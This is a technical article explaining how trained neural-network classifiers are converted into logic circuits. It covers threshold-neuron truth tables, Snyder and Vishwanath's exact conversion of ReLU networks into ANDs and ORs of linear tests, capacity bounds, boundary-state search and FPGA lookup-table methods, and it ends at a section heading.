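# Turning trained classifiers into logic circuits, and whether simpler circuits generalise

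## What a logic circuit for a trained classifier is

A logic circuit is a network of gates that maps bits to bits. Each gate performs one elementary operation: an AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, a XOR gate when exactly one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, for instance "spam" or "not spam" to an email. A trained classifier does this with a formula whose numerical constants another program has tuned on labelled examples. When the classifier is a neural network, the formula can hold anything from a dozen constants to many billions, and reading them one by one tells a person very little. Extracting a logic circuit means finding gates that give the same labels as the network, or nearly the same. (Interpretability papers often use "circuit" for a subset of a neural network's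 own neurons and connections, which is a different thing; the clearer word for that is subnetwork.)

The oldest motive for extraction is to describe the classifier in a form people can read. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, notes that users in a field such as medical diagnosis want to know how a system reaches its decisions before they trust it, and that a learned model may contain a relationship in the data that nobody had recognised. A readable result can be very short. For a dataset of mushrooms, *Extraction of logical rules and selection of features using neural networks* gives a rule that classes a mushroom as poisonous if it has any odour other than almond or anise. This rule makes 120 errors, an accuracy of 98.52%, and adding three more rules removes all of them.

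Verification is another motive. A program can check that a circuit has some property on every input, for example that a higher income never turns an approved loan into a refused one. It can run through all the inputs or use a satisfiability solver, which searches for an input that makes a given formula true. The result carries over to the network only if the circuit and the network give the same label on every input. A further motive is to reduce computation. Digital chips consist of gates, so they can run a small circuit without any multiplication. Chip designers have software that turns the description of a component into an optimised network of gates, and *GateWatch* (2026) applies those tools to trained classifiers with binary inputs and outputs.

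### From weights to a label

A neural network consists of neurons in layers. A neuron takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. In most modern networks that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit) or a close variant. The ReLU leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one by 0. Networks of the 1990s mostly used the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve that maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A simpler kind of neuron, the threshold neuron, outputs 1 ("fires") if the weighted sum reaches a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

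The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer produces scores. The label is the class with the largest score, or depends on the sign if there is only one score. Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the errors on the examples. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed, and the network is an ordinary mathematical function.

For example, a network with two ReLU neurons can act as a single XOR gate. Its inputs a and b are bits. The first neuron computes ReLU(a + b), the second computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and the score is the first output minus twice the second, minus 0.5. The score is −0.5 if both bits are 0, 0.5 if exactly one is 1, and 2 − 2 − 0.5 = −0.5 if both are 1. It is positive exactly when the bits differ, so the network computes XOR, which no single threshold neuron can do. The first neuron here takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so a ReLU neuron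 does not in general correspond to one bit, even when the inputs and the label are bits.

### Truth tables and a worked neuron

A Boolean function maps a fixed number of input bits to one output bit. Its truth table lists the output for every combination of inputs, so it has 2ⁿ rows for n bits. A literal is an input bit or its negation, and a sum of products is an OR of ANDs of literals. Every Boolean function can be written as a sum of products by taking, for each row with output 1, the AND of literals that is true on that row alone, and joining these ANDs with OR. A network whose inputs are bits therefore always has an exact circuit. The difficulty is the size of the truth table, which has about a million rows for 20 input bits and about 10²³⁶ for a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels.

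Take a threshold neuron with three input bits that fires when 2a + b + c is at least 2.

| a | b | c | 2a + b + c | Fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Five rows have output 1, so the recipe above gives five ANDs of three literals each. With two-input gates that takes ten ANDs and four ORs, plus three NOTs. But all four rows with a = 1 fire, so b and c make no difference there and the four ANDs shrink to the single literal a. The remaining row has b = c = 1 and a = 0. Since the neuron also fires when all three bits are 1, the condition on a is unnecessary and "b AND c" is enough. The whole neuron is

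a OR (b AND c),

which takes two gates instead of seventeen. The circuit also ignores the exact weights. A neuron that fires when 2.3a + 1.1b + 0.9c is at least 1.95 has the same truth table, and therefore the same circuit.

Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, give a procedure that builds this formula without writing out the table. It starts with the largest weight, which belongs to a. That weight reaches the threshold alone, so the formula begins "a OR". When a is false, the condition b + c ≥ 2 remains. Meeting it takes both b and c, so the rest of the formula is "b AND c".

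A negative weight becomes a NOT. In Craven's example, a neuron fires when 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ − 4x₅ exceeds 9, and the remaining input, x₄, has weight 0. Liu and colleagues' method replaces −4x₅ with 4(NOT x₅) − 4, which has the same value whether x₅ is 0 or 1. The condition becomes 6x₁ + 4x₂ + 4x₃ + 4(NOT x₅) > 13. The sum is at most 12 when x₁ is 0, so the neuron fires only when x₁ is 1 and at least two of x₂, x₃ and NOT x₅ are also 1. Craven's three extracted rules are together equivalent to this condition.

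Two measures of a circuit's size are its gate count and its description length, which is the number of bits needed to write the circuit down in a fixed code. A circuit can be smaller if some input combinations are don't-cares, meaning that they never occur or that nothing uses the output when they do.

### Turning real-valued inputs into bits

Many classifiers take inputs such as temperatures, prices or pixel intensities, but a circuit takes only bits. Numbers are usually converted to bits with thresholds. For example, a body temperature becomes the bit "at least 38 °C", and several thresholds on the same quantity give several bits. A feature with named values, such as the odour of a mushroom, gets one bit per value, and exactly one of those bits is 1. An advantage of these bits is that a reader knows what each one means.

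Thresholds can destroy information that the network uses. Suppose a network takes two numbers x and y between 0 and 1 and gives the label "positive" when x + y is at least 1, and the inputs are encoded as the two bits "x ≥ 0.5" and "y ≥ 0.5". The points (0.9, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2) have identical bits, but the network labels the first positive and the second negative, so no circuit on these bits can match it on both. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the best circuit matches the network on 75% of them, because it is always right where the two bits are equal and right half the time where they differ. More thresholds reduce the error but don't eliminate it. With k equal intervals on each input, the best circuit still differs from the network on 1/(2k) of inputs, so nine thresholds per input, or eighteen bits in all, raise agreement to 95%.

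A better choice of bit removes the loss entirely. The single bit "x + y ≥ 1" contains all the information this network uses, so the circuit is just a wire from that bit to the output. However, computing the bit requires arithmetic, and with hundreds of inputs such a test is no longer easy to read.

A computer stores every number as a finite string of bits, so in one sense the problem never arises. *Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* proves that, for a broad class of networks that compute with floating-point numbers (the usual machine format for fractions), the size of the network and the size of the matching Boolean rules are polynomially related. These networks can therefore always be converted in principle. But the individual bits mean nothing to a reader, and a polynomial increase in size can still be large.

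### Agreement and accuracy

An extracted circuit's agreement with the network, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of new inputs on which the two give the same label. The circuit's accuracy is the share of new inputs on which it gives the correct label.

| | Agreement with the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 100% | 90% |
| Circuit A | 92% | 98% |
| Circuit B | 98% | 88% |

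Circuit A differs from the network on 80 inputs, all of which the network got wrong. Circuit B differs on 20, all of which the network got right. Circuit B therefore describes the network more faithfully but is the worse classifier. With two labels, a circuit's accuracy equals the network's accuracy, plus the share of inputs where the circuit differs from the network and the network is wrong, minus the share where it differs and the network is right.

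Both kinds of gap occur in practice. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik extracted decision trees from networks that recognise promoters, stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The networks were 90.6% accurate and the trees 87.6%, but the two agreed on only 85.7% of test examples. The trees were therefore correct more often than they agreed with the networks they were meant to describe. With two classes and 468 examples, these percentages imply that the trees disagreed with the networks about 40 times when the networks were right and about 26 times when they were wrong. Craven's thesis reports the opposite case. In diagnosing faults in telephone lines, his trees agreed with a group of networks on 89.3% of test examples but were only 63.3% accurate, because the networks were only 65.3% accurate.

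An exact conversion is a circuit that gives the network's label on every input, so it has the same accuracy as the network. *NN2Rules* (2022) extracts a complete list of rules that agrees with the network on 100% of inputs by construction, and therefore has the same test accuracy. A shortened list was easier to read but lost some agreement and a little accuracy. A circuit can predict new data better than its network only if it disagrees with the network on some inputs. This may happen with a surrogate, which is a circuit fitted to the network's labels on a sample of inputs. An auditor who wants to know what a deployed network does needs agreement, while an engineer who will replace the network with the circuit needs accuracy.

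### Early history

The link between neurons and logic is older than trained networks. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) modelled a nerve cell as a unit that fires when enough of its excitatory synapses are active at once and none of its inhibitory ones is, and otherwise stays silent. An input can have several synapses on the same cell, and their number acts as a whole-number weight. Their first theorem turns a cell into a formula by taking each group of inputs whose synapses together suffice to fire it, joining the members of each group by AND, joining the groups by OR, and requiring every inhibitory input to be silent. For example, a cell that needs two active synapses, and has two from a and one each from b and c, gives a OR (b AND c) after redundant groups are removed. In a net without loops, substituting these formulas into one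 another expresses every cell in terms of the outermost inputs. Conversely, the second theorem builds a net for any formula of this kind, which excludes formulas that are true when all inputs are silent. McCulloch and Pitts designed their nets by hand, and dealt with learning only by replacing a net that learns with an equivalent fixed net.

By the 1990s researchers had networks whose formulas nobody had designed, and they wanted to recover those formulas. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, Trepan, uses the network only to label inputs. It grows a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in a label, and extends the tree where it expects the largest gain in agreement with the network. When a branch has too few training examples, Trepan generates new inputs that satisfy the tests above that branch and uses the network to label them. Tsukimoto (1997), in *Extracting Propositions from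 Trained Neural Networks*, instead approximated each unit inside the network by a Boolean function. His later patent, *Method, apparatus and storage medium configured to analyze predictive accuracy*, gives the rule: a combination of bits counts as 1 if the unit's output for it is at least 0.5. The formulas for the hidden units are then substituted into the formula for the output unit, and Tsukimoto expected large savings in memory and time wherever the result could replace the network. Applying the rule to every combination takes exponential time, so he built the formula from short ANDs upward, but Liu and colleagues point out that the method can fail if the limit on their length is too low. Rounding can also cause errors. If two hidden units both output 0.6 and the next unit fires when their sum reaches 1.5, it does not fire on the real sum of 1.2 but would fire on the rounded sum of 2.

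## Rewriting a ReLU network exactly as ANDs and ORs of linear tests

A linear test, such as "x + y ≥ 1", multiplies each input by a constant, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. In *Deep Networks as Logical Circuits*, Snyder and Vishwanath (2020) prove that a ReLU network with two labels can be converted into a circuit of ANDs and ORs whose input bits are the answers to linear tests. Their method works for any fully connected network, in which each neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Unlike Tsukimoto's method, it involves no rounding, and the circuit gives the same label as the network on every input.

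In what follows, the network's label is True when its score is at least 0 and False otherwise.

### Turning ReLUs into a maximum and a minimum

A ReLU neuron is on when its weighted sum z is positive and off otherwise. Its output, ReLU(z), is the maximum of μz over μ = 0 (off) and μ = 1 (on).

Suppose the next layer multiplies this output by 3. Then 3 ReLU(z) is the maximum of 3μz over the same two settings. If the weight is −3, the order reverses, and −3 ReLU(z) is the minimum of −3τz over τ = 0 and τ = 1. (The second letter only serves to keep the minimum apart from the maximum.) Adding up the terms of a network with one hidden layer gives

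score = max over μ of min over τ of P(μ, τ, x),

where μ holds the settings of the neurons with positive outgoing weights and τ those of the neurons with negative ones. Once all the settings are fixed, each ReLU contributes either its weighted sum or nothing, so P is a linear function of the input x plus a constant.

The gates come from comparing the score with 0. A maximum is at least 0 exactly when at least one of its candidates is, which is an OR. A minimum is at least 0 exactly when all of its candidates are, which is an AND. Hence the network's label is True exactly when

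OR over μ of AND over τ of [P(μ, τ, x) ≥ 0]

is true, and each expression in square brackets is a linear test.

### Two conversions by hand

One example is a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and the score ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(−x − 1) − 1. Both outgoing weights are positive, so the score is a maximum over the four on/off combinations of the neurons, with no minimum.

| First neuron | Second neuron | P | Test P ≥ 0 |
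|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 | never true |
| on | off | x − 2 | x ≥ 2 |
| off | on | −x − 2 | x ≤ −2 |
| on | on | −3 | never true |

A test that is never true adds nothing to an OR, so the circuit is

x ≥ 2 OR x ≤ −2.

Flipping all the signs gives the score 1 − ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1). Both outgoing weights are now negative, so the circuit joins the four tests 1 ≥ 0, x ≤ 2, x ≥ −2 and 3 ≥ 0 with AND. The first and last always hold, so the circuit simplifies to "x ≤ 2 AND x ≥ −2". This is the negation of the first circuit except at x = 2 and x = −2, where both scores are 0 and both circuits output True.

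A network with both positive and negative weights needs both AND and OR gates. The XOR network described earlier has the score ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1) − 0.5, where s = a + b. The first neuron has a positive outgoing weight and gets the setting μ, while the second has a negative outgoing weight and gets the setting τ.

| μ | τ | P | Test P ≥ 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | never true |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 − 2s | s ≤ 0.75 |
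| 1 | 0 | s − 0.5 | s ≥ 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 − s | s ≤ 1.5 |

Each value of μ gives one AND. The AND for μ = 0 contains a test that is never true, so it is false. The AND for μ = 1 is "s ≥ 0.5 AND s ≤ 1.5", and this is the whole circuit. If a and b are bits, then s ≥ 0.5 means a OR b, and s ≤ 1.5 means NOT (a AND b). The circuit becomes

(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b),

which is XOR. The conversion never has to represent the first neuron's output, which does not fit into a single bit. On bit inputs every linear test is a threshold neuron, and the methods for threshold neurons then turn it into gates.

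### Networks with several layers

With more layers, a neuron's effect on the score depends on all the weights between it and the output. In the score 1 − ReLU(2 − ReLU(x)), for example, the outer ReLU has a negative weight, so it becomes a minimum over its setting τ, which is 0 or 1. This gives 1 − 2τ + τ ReLU(x). The inner ReLU passes through two negative weights, whose signs cancel, so it becomes a maximum over its own setting μ. The score is then the minimum over τ of the maximum over μ of 1 − 2τ + τμx. For τ = 0 the value is 1, and the test always holds. For τ = 1 the tests are −1 ≥ 0 and x − 1 ≥ 0, joined by OR. The first never holds, so the circuit reduces to "x ≥ 1".

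A neuron can connect to the output along some paths with an even number of negative weights and others with an odd number. Snyder and Vishwanath therefore give each neuron two settings, μ and τ, and swap their roles at every negative weight. By their Theorem 1, the score of a network with any number of hidden layers is an alternating series of maxima and minima, one pair per layer, over linear functions of the input. The label is the corresponding alternation of ORs and ANDs.

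The formula in Theorem 1 is exact but far too long to use. With n hidden neurons, there are 2ⁿ choices for μ and 2ⁿ for τ, so the formula can have up to 4ⁿ linear tests, or about a trillion for twenty neurons.

### Why only states at the decision boundary matter

Most of those tests are unnecessary. The network's state for a given input is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. In the max-min formula, if μ is set to the actual state, then for every τ, P is at least the score, and if τ is set to the actual state, then for every μ, P is at most the score.

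The OR always matches the label. When the score is at least 0, the AND for the actual state contains only true tests, so the OR is true. When the score is negative, every AND contains a false test, the one where τ is the actual state, so the OR is false. The formula can therefore omit settings that match no possible input, any μ that occurs only where the label is False, and any τ that occurs only where the label is True.

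Theorem 2 goes further. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score changes sign, and a boundary state is a state that occurs there. Snyder and Vishwanath prove that the formula still gives the right label everywhere if both μ and τ range over boundary states alone. The proof uses Farkas' lemma, a standard result about systems of linear inequalities. The shortened formula no longer reproduces the score itself, only its sign, but a classifier needs nothing more. (A network that gives every input the same label has no boundary, and its circuit is a constant.)

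In the first example, the boundary consists of the points 2 and −2. Only the first neuron is on at 2, and only the second is on at −2. Both are off when x is between −1 and 1, away from the boundary, and they are never both on, because x would have to be above 1 and below −1. The tests for these two states were never true. In the XOR network, with s treated as a real number, the boundary is at s = 0.5 and s = 1.5. The first neuron is on at both points, so μ = 0 drops out, and the two remaining tests form the circuit.

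With B boundary states there are at most B² tests, one for each pair of μ and τ, so the circuit's size depends on how many states the boundary passes through, however many neurons the network has. Snyder and Vishwanath also checked the theory numerically on a trained network. The formula over all the states that occur matched the network's score to within rounding error. The formula over boundary states gave different values but the same label everywhere they plotted it.

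### Six tests for a nine-layer network

Snyder and Vishwanath trained three network architectures, with three, six and nine hidden layers, on three artificial datasets of points in the plane. A straight line can separate the classes in the easiest dataset, and each harder dataset contains a copy of the easier one.

The nine-layer network trained on the middle dataset has 622 states, but only six occur at the decision boundary. Its circuit is an OR of six linear tests. An input is labelled False only if it fails all six, so the False region is convex, with at most six sides. The inputs are two-dimensional, so each test takes three constants and the circuit takes 18. Snyder and Vishwanath describe the six tests as partly redundant.

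The caption to this example gives the network's size as about 700,000 parameters, but the paper's table of architectures lists 1,743. The caption seems to repeat the figure from the next column, 709,558, which is an upper bound on the network's VC dimension (a measure of capacity explained below). The reduction from 1,743 constants to 18 is still large, but it is about a hundredfold, not the almost 40,000-fold that the caption would imply.

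Plots of where each neuron switches between on and off show why there are few boundary states. First-layer neurons switch along straight lines, and later neurons switch along bent ones. The decision boundary can bend only where it crosses one of these lines, and in the trained networks it crossed few of them. Most of the lines lay next to one another in shells roughly parallel to the boundary, and they moved away from it during training. Extra layers added more shells, which complicated the score but not the boundary.

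This regularity came from the data. Networks of every size trained on the separable dataset became linear or almost linear classifiers. When Snyder and Vishwanath added noisy points to that dataset, the same architecture produced a more complicated boundary. A network can even fit random labels, and the theorems don't guarantee that its circuit would then be small.

### Handwritten digits

MNIST is a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Snyder and Vishwanath trained networks to label the digits 5–9 True and 0–4 False, using only those two labels in training. The circuits were much larger than those for inputs in the plane, so the paper shows only the part nearest the output.

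Interpreting a weighted sum of 784 pixels by reading its weights is not practical. The researchers instead took each intermediate classifier, meaning a part of the circuit that outputs one bit, and recorded the share of Zeros, Ones, Twos and so on that it labels True. In almost every network, some intermediate classifiers picked out a single digit. In one network, with 98% training accuracy and 94% validation accuracy, the circuit near the output was simple enough to describe in one plain English sentence.

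Other circuits were less sensible. In one, an intermediate classifier separated the two groups almost correctly but missed many Sevens. The circuit combined it, using OR, with a classifier that was true for both Sevens and Zeros, then used an AND to remove the Zeros. It is unclear why the network would include the Zeros.

These examples come from 21 training runs, nearly all of which gave somewhat different circuits. Snyder and Vishwanath chose which to show mainly by whether they fitted on a page, so the circuits shown are probably tidier than is typical. Each circuit as a whole matches its network exactly, but a component's name, such as "the test for Fours", only summarises how that component treats a sample of images.

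### Repairing an overfitted network

One of the networks, trained on only 1,000 images, classified all of them correctly but only 78% of the test images. In its circuit, an intermediate classifier had trouble telling Fours from the digits 5–9, and another component served to exclude the Fours. Together they worked perfectly on the training images but badly on new ones.

| Share of Fours labelled True (wrongly) | Training images | Test images |
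|---|---|---|
| Intermediate classifier | 9% | 48% |
| Whole network | 0% | 45% |
| Circuit after the repair | – | 9% |

Snyder and Vishwanath concluded that the component had memorised the training Fours. They trained a second network on 250 of the same 1,000 images to label Fours False and the digits 5–9 True, then replaced the component with it. Accuracy on test images rose from 78% to 83%.

They found the fault by comparing training images with test images, and they also measured the gain on test images. They mention no separate set held back for the final measurement, so the gain is a biased estimate of the improvement on new data. The bias is probably small, because they were choosing among a handful of components and, if they used all 10,000 MNIST test images, the sampling error of an accuracy near 80% is about 0.4 percentage points. The larger limitation is that this is a single repair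 of a single network.

The replacement was trained with labels showing which images are Fours, and the original network never had those labels. Some of the gain may come from them, and Snyder and Vishwanath do not compare the repair with simply training a new network on all ten digits. They also attribute most of the 22-point gap between training and test accuracy to the Fours. But Fours make up only about a tenth of MNIST, so mislabelling 45% of them accounts for about 4.5 percentage points of the gap, and the rest must come from other errors.

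The repaired circuit is no longer an exact conversion, since it disagrees with the network, mostly on Fours.

### A measure of capacity that counts the circuit

Snyder and Vishwanath also used the circuit to ask why large networks predict new data well. They start from the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is 3, because lines can split three points that are not in a row in all eight ways, but no set of four points can be split in all sixteen ways. With m training examples and VC dimension d, the gap between training error and error on new data is roughly at most √(d/m).

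A theorem of Goldberg and Jerrum from 1995 bounds the VC dimension of families defined by logical formulas. Applied to the circuit of a ReLU network, the bound is

2k log₂(8esd),

where e is the constant 2.718. The other letters have the following meanings:

- k is the number of adjustable parameters, counted after a simplification. If several neurons in a layer always switch together along the decision boundary, one neuron can stand for all of them, and a layer reduced to a single neuron disappears.
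- s is the number of linear tests, which is the square of the number of boundary states.
- d is the number of layers left after the simplification. It enters because the weights of successive layers multiply, so each test is a polynomial in the weights of degree up to d.

For a network that has learned a single straight line, k = 2 (a slope and an intercept), s = 1 and d = 1, and the formula gives 18. The true value is 3, so the bound is loose even here. k has by far the most influence because s and d are inside a logarithm. Doubling k doubles the bound, while doubling s only adds 2k.

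The next table gives the measure for all nine combinations of architecture and dataset. The brackets show the number of boundary states and the total number of states found.

| | 3 layers, 107 parameters | 6 layers, 517 parameters | 9 layers, 1,743 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest data | 18 (1 of 36) | 74 (2 of 80) | 74 (2 of 167) |
| Middle data | 380 (10 of 121) | 252 (8 of 166) | 335 (6 of 622) |
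| Hardest data | 1,870 (38 of 247) | 806 (19 of 507) | 22,000 (144 of 2,884) |
| Bound from the architecture alone | 8,400 | 101,000 | 710,000 |

The bottom row is the usual VC bound, which covers every setting of the weights and so grows quickly with the size of the network. On the middle dataset, the new measure barely changes between three and nine layers, although the total number of states grows fivefold. This is because the added neurons switch on or off away from the decision boundary, where the measure does not count them.

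Results on the hardest dataset do not support Snyder and Vishwanath's description of their bounds as extremely robust to added depth. On that dataset, the measure falls from 1,870 to 806 and then jumps to 22,000 at nine layers. With 144 boundary states the logarithm is only about 20, so k must have risen to 500 or more. The neurons along that boundary no longer switched together. Each figure comes from one trained network, so the jump could be an accident of that run or the start of a trend. Reducing the estimated gap to 10 percentage points takes 100 times as many examples as the value of the measure. For the nine-layer networks, that is 33,500 examples on the middle dataset and 2.2 million on the hardest.

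A more basic problem, which Snyder and Vishwanath acknowledge, is that a VC bound applies to a family of classifiers chosen before anyone sees the data, and they read the form of the circuit off a network already trained on that data. If the family could be chosen after training, one could define it to contain only the trained classifier and get a VC dimension of 0, however poorly that classifier generalised. Someone who decides in advance to fit an OR of six linear tests in the plane can use the bound, with k = 18, s = 6 and d = 1, and finds that the VC dimension is at most 253. For a circuit extracted after training, the number describes the network's complexity but doesn't limit its error. A guarantee would also have to account for the choice of form, as bounds based on description length do.

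### Finding the boundary states

Theorem 2 assumes a complete list of boundary states, which is hard to get. To look for these states, Snyder and Vishwanath evaluated the network at evenly spaced points on a grid, noted the state and label at each, and kept the states that occurred with both labels. A grid with 100 points per axis has 10,000 points for two inputs and a trillion for six. A grid over MNIST's pixels is impossible, so they put a linear layer of four to six neurons in front of the network before training it, then searched over that layer's outputs. Because the layer is linear, every linear test on its outputs is also a linear test on the pixels.

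A grid can also miss a state whose region is narrower than the grid's spacing. The circuit then lacks some tests and may give wrong labels, so the conversion is exact only if the list of states is complete. Snyder and Vishwanath named efficiently computing boundary states from the weights as an open problem.

Much of the later progress on it comes from control engineering. Engineers train ReLU networks as barrier functions, whose zero boundary is meant to separate a machine's safe states from its unsafe ones. To prove that the barrier works, they have to examine every region the boundary passes through, which is essentially the list that Theorem 2 requires. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) still cuts the input space into cubes, but it computes upper and lower bounds on the score over each cube. It discards a cube only if the bounds rule out a change of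 sign, so it can't miss parts of the boundary that lie between grid points. The number of cubes still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

A search along the boundary avoids the cubes. All the inputs with the same state form a region bounded by flat sides, and within it the score is linear. Whether the boundary crosses the region, or one of its sides, is then a question about linear inequalities, which a linear program answers quickly. *SEEV* (2024) combines such a test with a search from each region to its neighbours. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, work as follows:

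1. Pick two inputs with scores of opposite sign, and halve the segment between them until it is very short.
2. Find a region near the segment that the boundary crosses.
3. For each side of that region, solve a linear program to see whether the boundary meets it. If so, add the regions beyond it that the boundary also crosses.
4. Repeat for every new region until no more appear.

Ren and colleagues prove that this finds every such region if the boundary is connected. Even a tiny network can have a disconnected boundary. For example, the boundary of "x ≥ 2 OR x ≤ −2" is two separate points, so a search that starts at 2 never reaches −2. It would produce the circuit "x ≥ 2", which is wrong for half of the True inputs. Restarting from other pairs of points can find more pieces of the boundary but cannot prove that none is left.

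The running time also rises steeply with the number of inputs. For networks with two hidden layers of 12 neurons, Ren and colleagues' program took about 565 times as long on a system with six inputs as on one with four. Part of the difference comes from the safety check included in these times, which is harder for the six-input system because that system is nonlinear.

Listing all the regions and keeping those the boundary crosses also works when the boundary is disconnected. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, start from the region containing any input and flip one neuron at a time, using a linear program to check whether the flipped state belongs to a neighbouring region. They prove that, for almost all weights, a region has on average at most twice as many neighbours as the network has inputs, however wide or deep the network is. Each step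 is therefore manageable, but there can be too many regions to list. Networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons had on average about 620,000 regions with four inputs and about 5 million with five. Gaines and Bi stopped the search after 8 million regions for a 128-neuron network that predicts house prices from eight inputs.

A much faster method for all networks is unlikely. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting the regions of a network with a single hidden layer is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Exact conversions into other forms face the same growth. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) turns a network into a decision tree, and notes that the number of states grows exponentially with neurons and layers. Other exact methods, such as the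 region search in *Expressivity Saturation* (2026), are practical mainly for two-dimensional pictures. These results concern all the regions, but the boundary may cross very few of them, as with the six states out of 622.

For larger networks, one option is to convert only the last layers. Gaines and Bi listed every region for the last three layers of a digit network, which had eight neurons each and took five numbers from the earlier layers as input. A circuit built from such a list would match those layers exactly. But its linear tests would apply to the five hidden numbers, which are nonlinear functions of the image, and someone would still have to work out what those numbers mean.

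## Turning binary neurons into truth tables and small circuits

The search for boundary states is unnecessary if every neuron outputs a bit. If the inputs to a network of these binary neurons are also bits, each neuron computes a Boolean function, so the network is already a circuit whose gates are threshold neurons. The remaining steps are to replace each neuron with ordinary gates and shrink the resulting circuit.

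Few networks have binary neurons unless someone trains them that way. Training adjusts the weights by following a slope, but a step from 0 to 1 is flat almost everywhere. *NullaNet* (Nazemi, Pasandi and Pedram, 2018) uses the step to compute outputs but substitutes the slope of a gentler function when adjusting the weights, which can be any real numbers. The first layer takes real-valued inputs and the last produces real-valued scores, so only the layers in between become gates.

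### Tabulating a neuron

The work of writing out a neuron's truth table doesn't depend on its weights, but it doubles with each extra input. Nine binary inputs give 512 rows, and 32 give about four billion. In many networks a neuron takes input from hundreds of others, so tabulating it requires either fewer connections or a shorter table.

*LogicNets* (Umuroglu, Akhauri and colleagues, 2020) limited each neuron to a few random connections, chosen before training, and gave it a two- or three-bit output. A neuron with seven two-bit inputs has 14 input bits, and the paper allowed at most 15, which gives a truth table of 32,768 rows. The target was an FPGA, a reprogrammable chip made of small lookup tables with six input bits each. By the paper's formula, a neuron with X input bits and one output bit takes about 2^(X−4)/3 of these lookup tables, which is 85 for 12 bits and almost 90 million for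 32.

| Task and network | Test accuracy | Lookup tables by the formula | After simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics, small | 67.8% | 330 | 214 |
| Particle physics, large | 71.8% | 303,285 | 37,931 |
| Network intrusion, small | 83.88% | 473,308 | 3,586 |
| Network intrusion, medium | 91.30% | 754,292 | 15,949 |

Standard chip-design software simplified the circuits, and simulations confirmed that they gave the same results as the trained networks. The small intrusion network shrank 132-fold, so it used very little of what its tables could express.

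Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models with Truth Tables*, set the limit at nine bits. Their basic unit is a filter, which applies the same function at several positions along the list of inputs. The filter's inputs and output are bits, but it contains two layers of real-valued weights with a ReLU between them, so it can compute XOR, which a single threshold neuron cannot. Each position gives one rule, which is a small circuit, and the model predicts the label from a weighted sum of the rules' outputs.

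These rules are exact but not especially short. On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the larger of two models reached 85.1% accuracy with 288 rules, while a rival method, a linear model over rules, reached 85.2% with 16. Benamira and colleagues acknowledge that the rival offers a better trade-off, but report that, unlike their method, it could not handle datasets with over 20,000 features.

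NullaNet keeps all the connections and shortens the table instead. It records only the rows that occur when the training examples pass through the network, and lets the output take either value on all other rows. The table then has at most one row per training example, however many inputs the neuron has.

| | Input bits per neuron | Rows with a fixed output | Where circuit and network must match |
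|---|---|---|---|
| NullaNet | no limit | those seen in training | training examples |
| LogicNets | at most 15 | all | every input |
| Truth-table networks | at most 9 | all | every input, until someone merges similar rules |

*A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (2025) accordingly describes NullaNet's results as approximate.

### Prime implicants and Quine–McCluskey

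An implicant of a Boolean function is an AND of literals that is true only on rows where the function is 1. It is prime if removing any literal would make it true on a row with output 0. The Quine–McCluskey method finds all the prime implicants by merging rows, then picks a smallest set of them. For the neuron a OR (b AND c), with each row written as the values of a, b and c, it works as follows:

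1. Start from the rows with output 1, which are 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111.
2. Merge every two rows that differ in one position and put a dash there. This gives 10–, 1–0, 1–1, 11– and –11.
3. Merge again. 10– and 11– give 1––, as do 1–0 and 1–1, but nothing merges with –11.
4. The patterns that no longer merge are the prime implicants: 1––, which is "a", and –11, which is "b AND c".
5. Choose the fewest that cover all the rows. Only "a" covers 100 and only "b AND c" covers 011, so the formula needs both.

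Benamira and colleagues use this method, which is quick for nine bits. It becomes slow for larger functions because the number of prime implicants can grow almost as fast as 3ⁿ, and choosing the fewest that cover the function is also a hard problem.

Espresso, the standard heuristic, does not guarantee a shortest formula. It starts with a set of ANDs that covers the required rows and deletes literals from each AND as long as it stays false wherever the output must be 0. It then drops redundant ANDs, shrinks the remaining ones so that each covers fewer rows, and repeats the process. In the largest experiments in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026) found that Espresso did not finish within three hours when given all the input bits. They got results by running it repeatedly on a few influential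 bits and joining the pieces with XOR.

### Circuits with more than two levels

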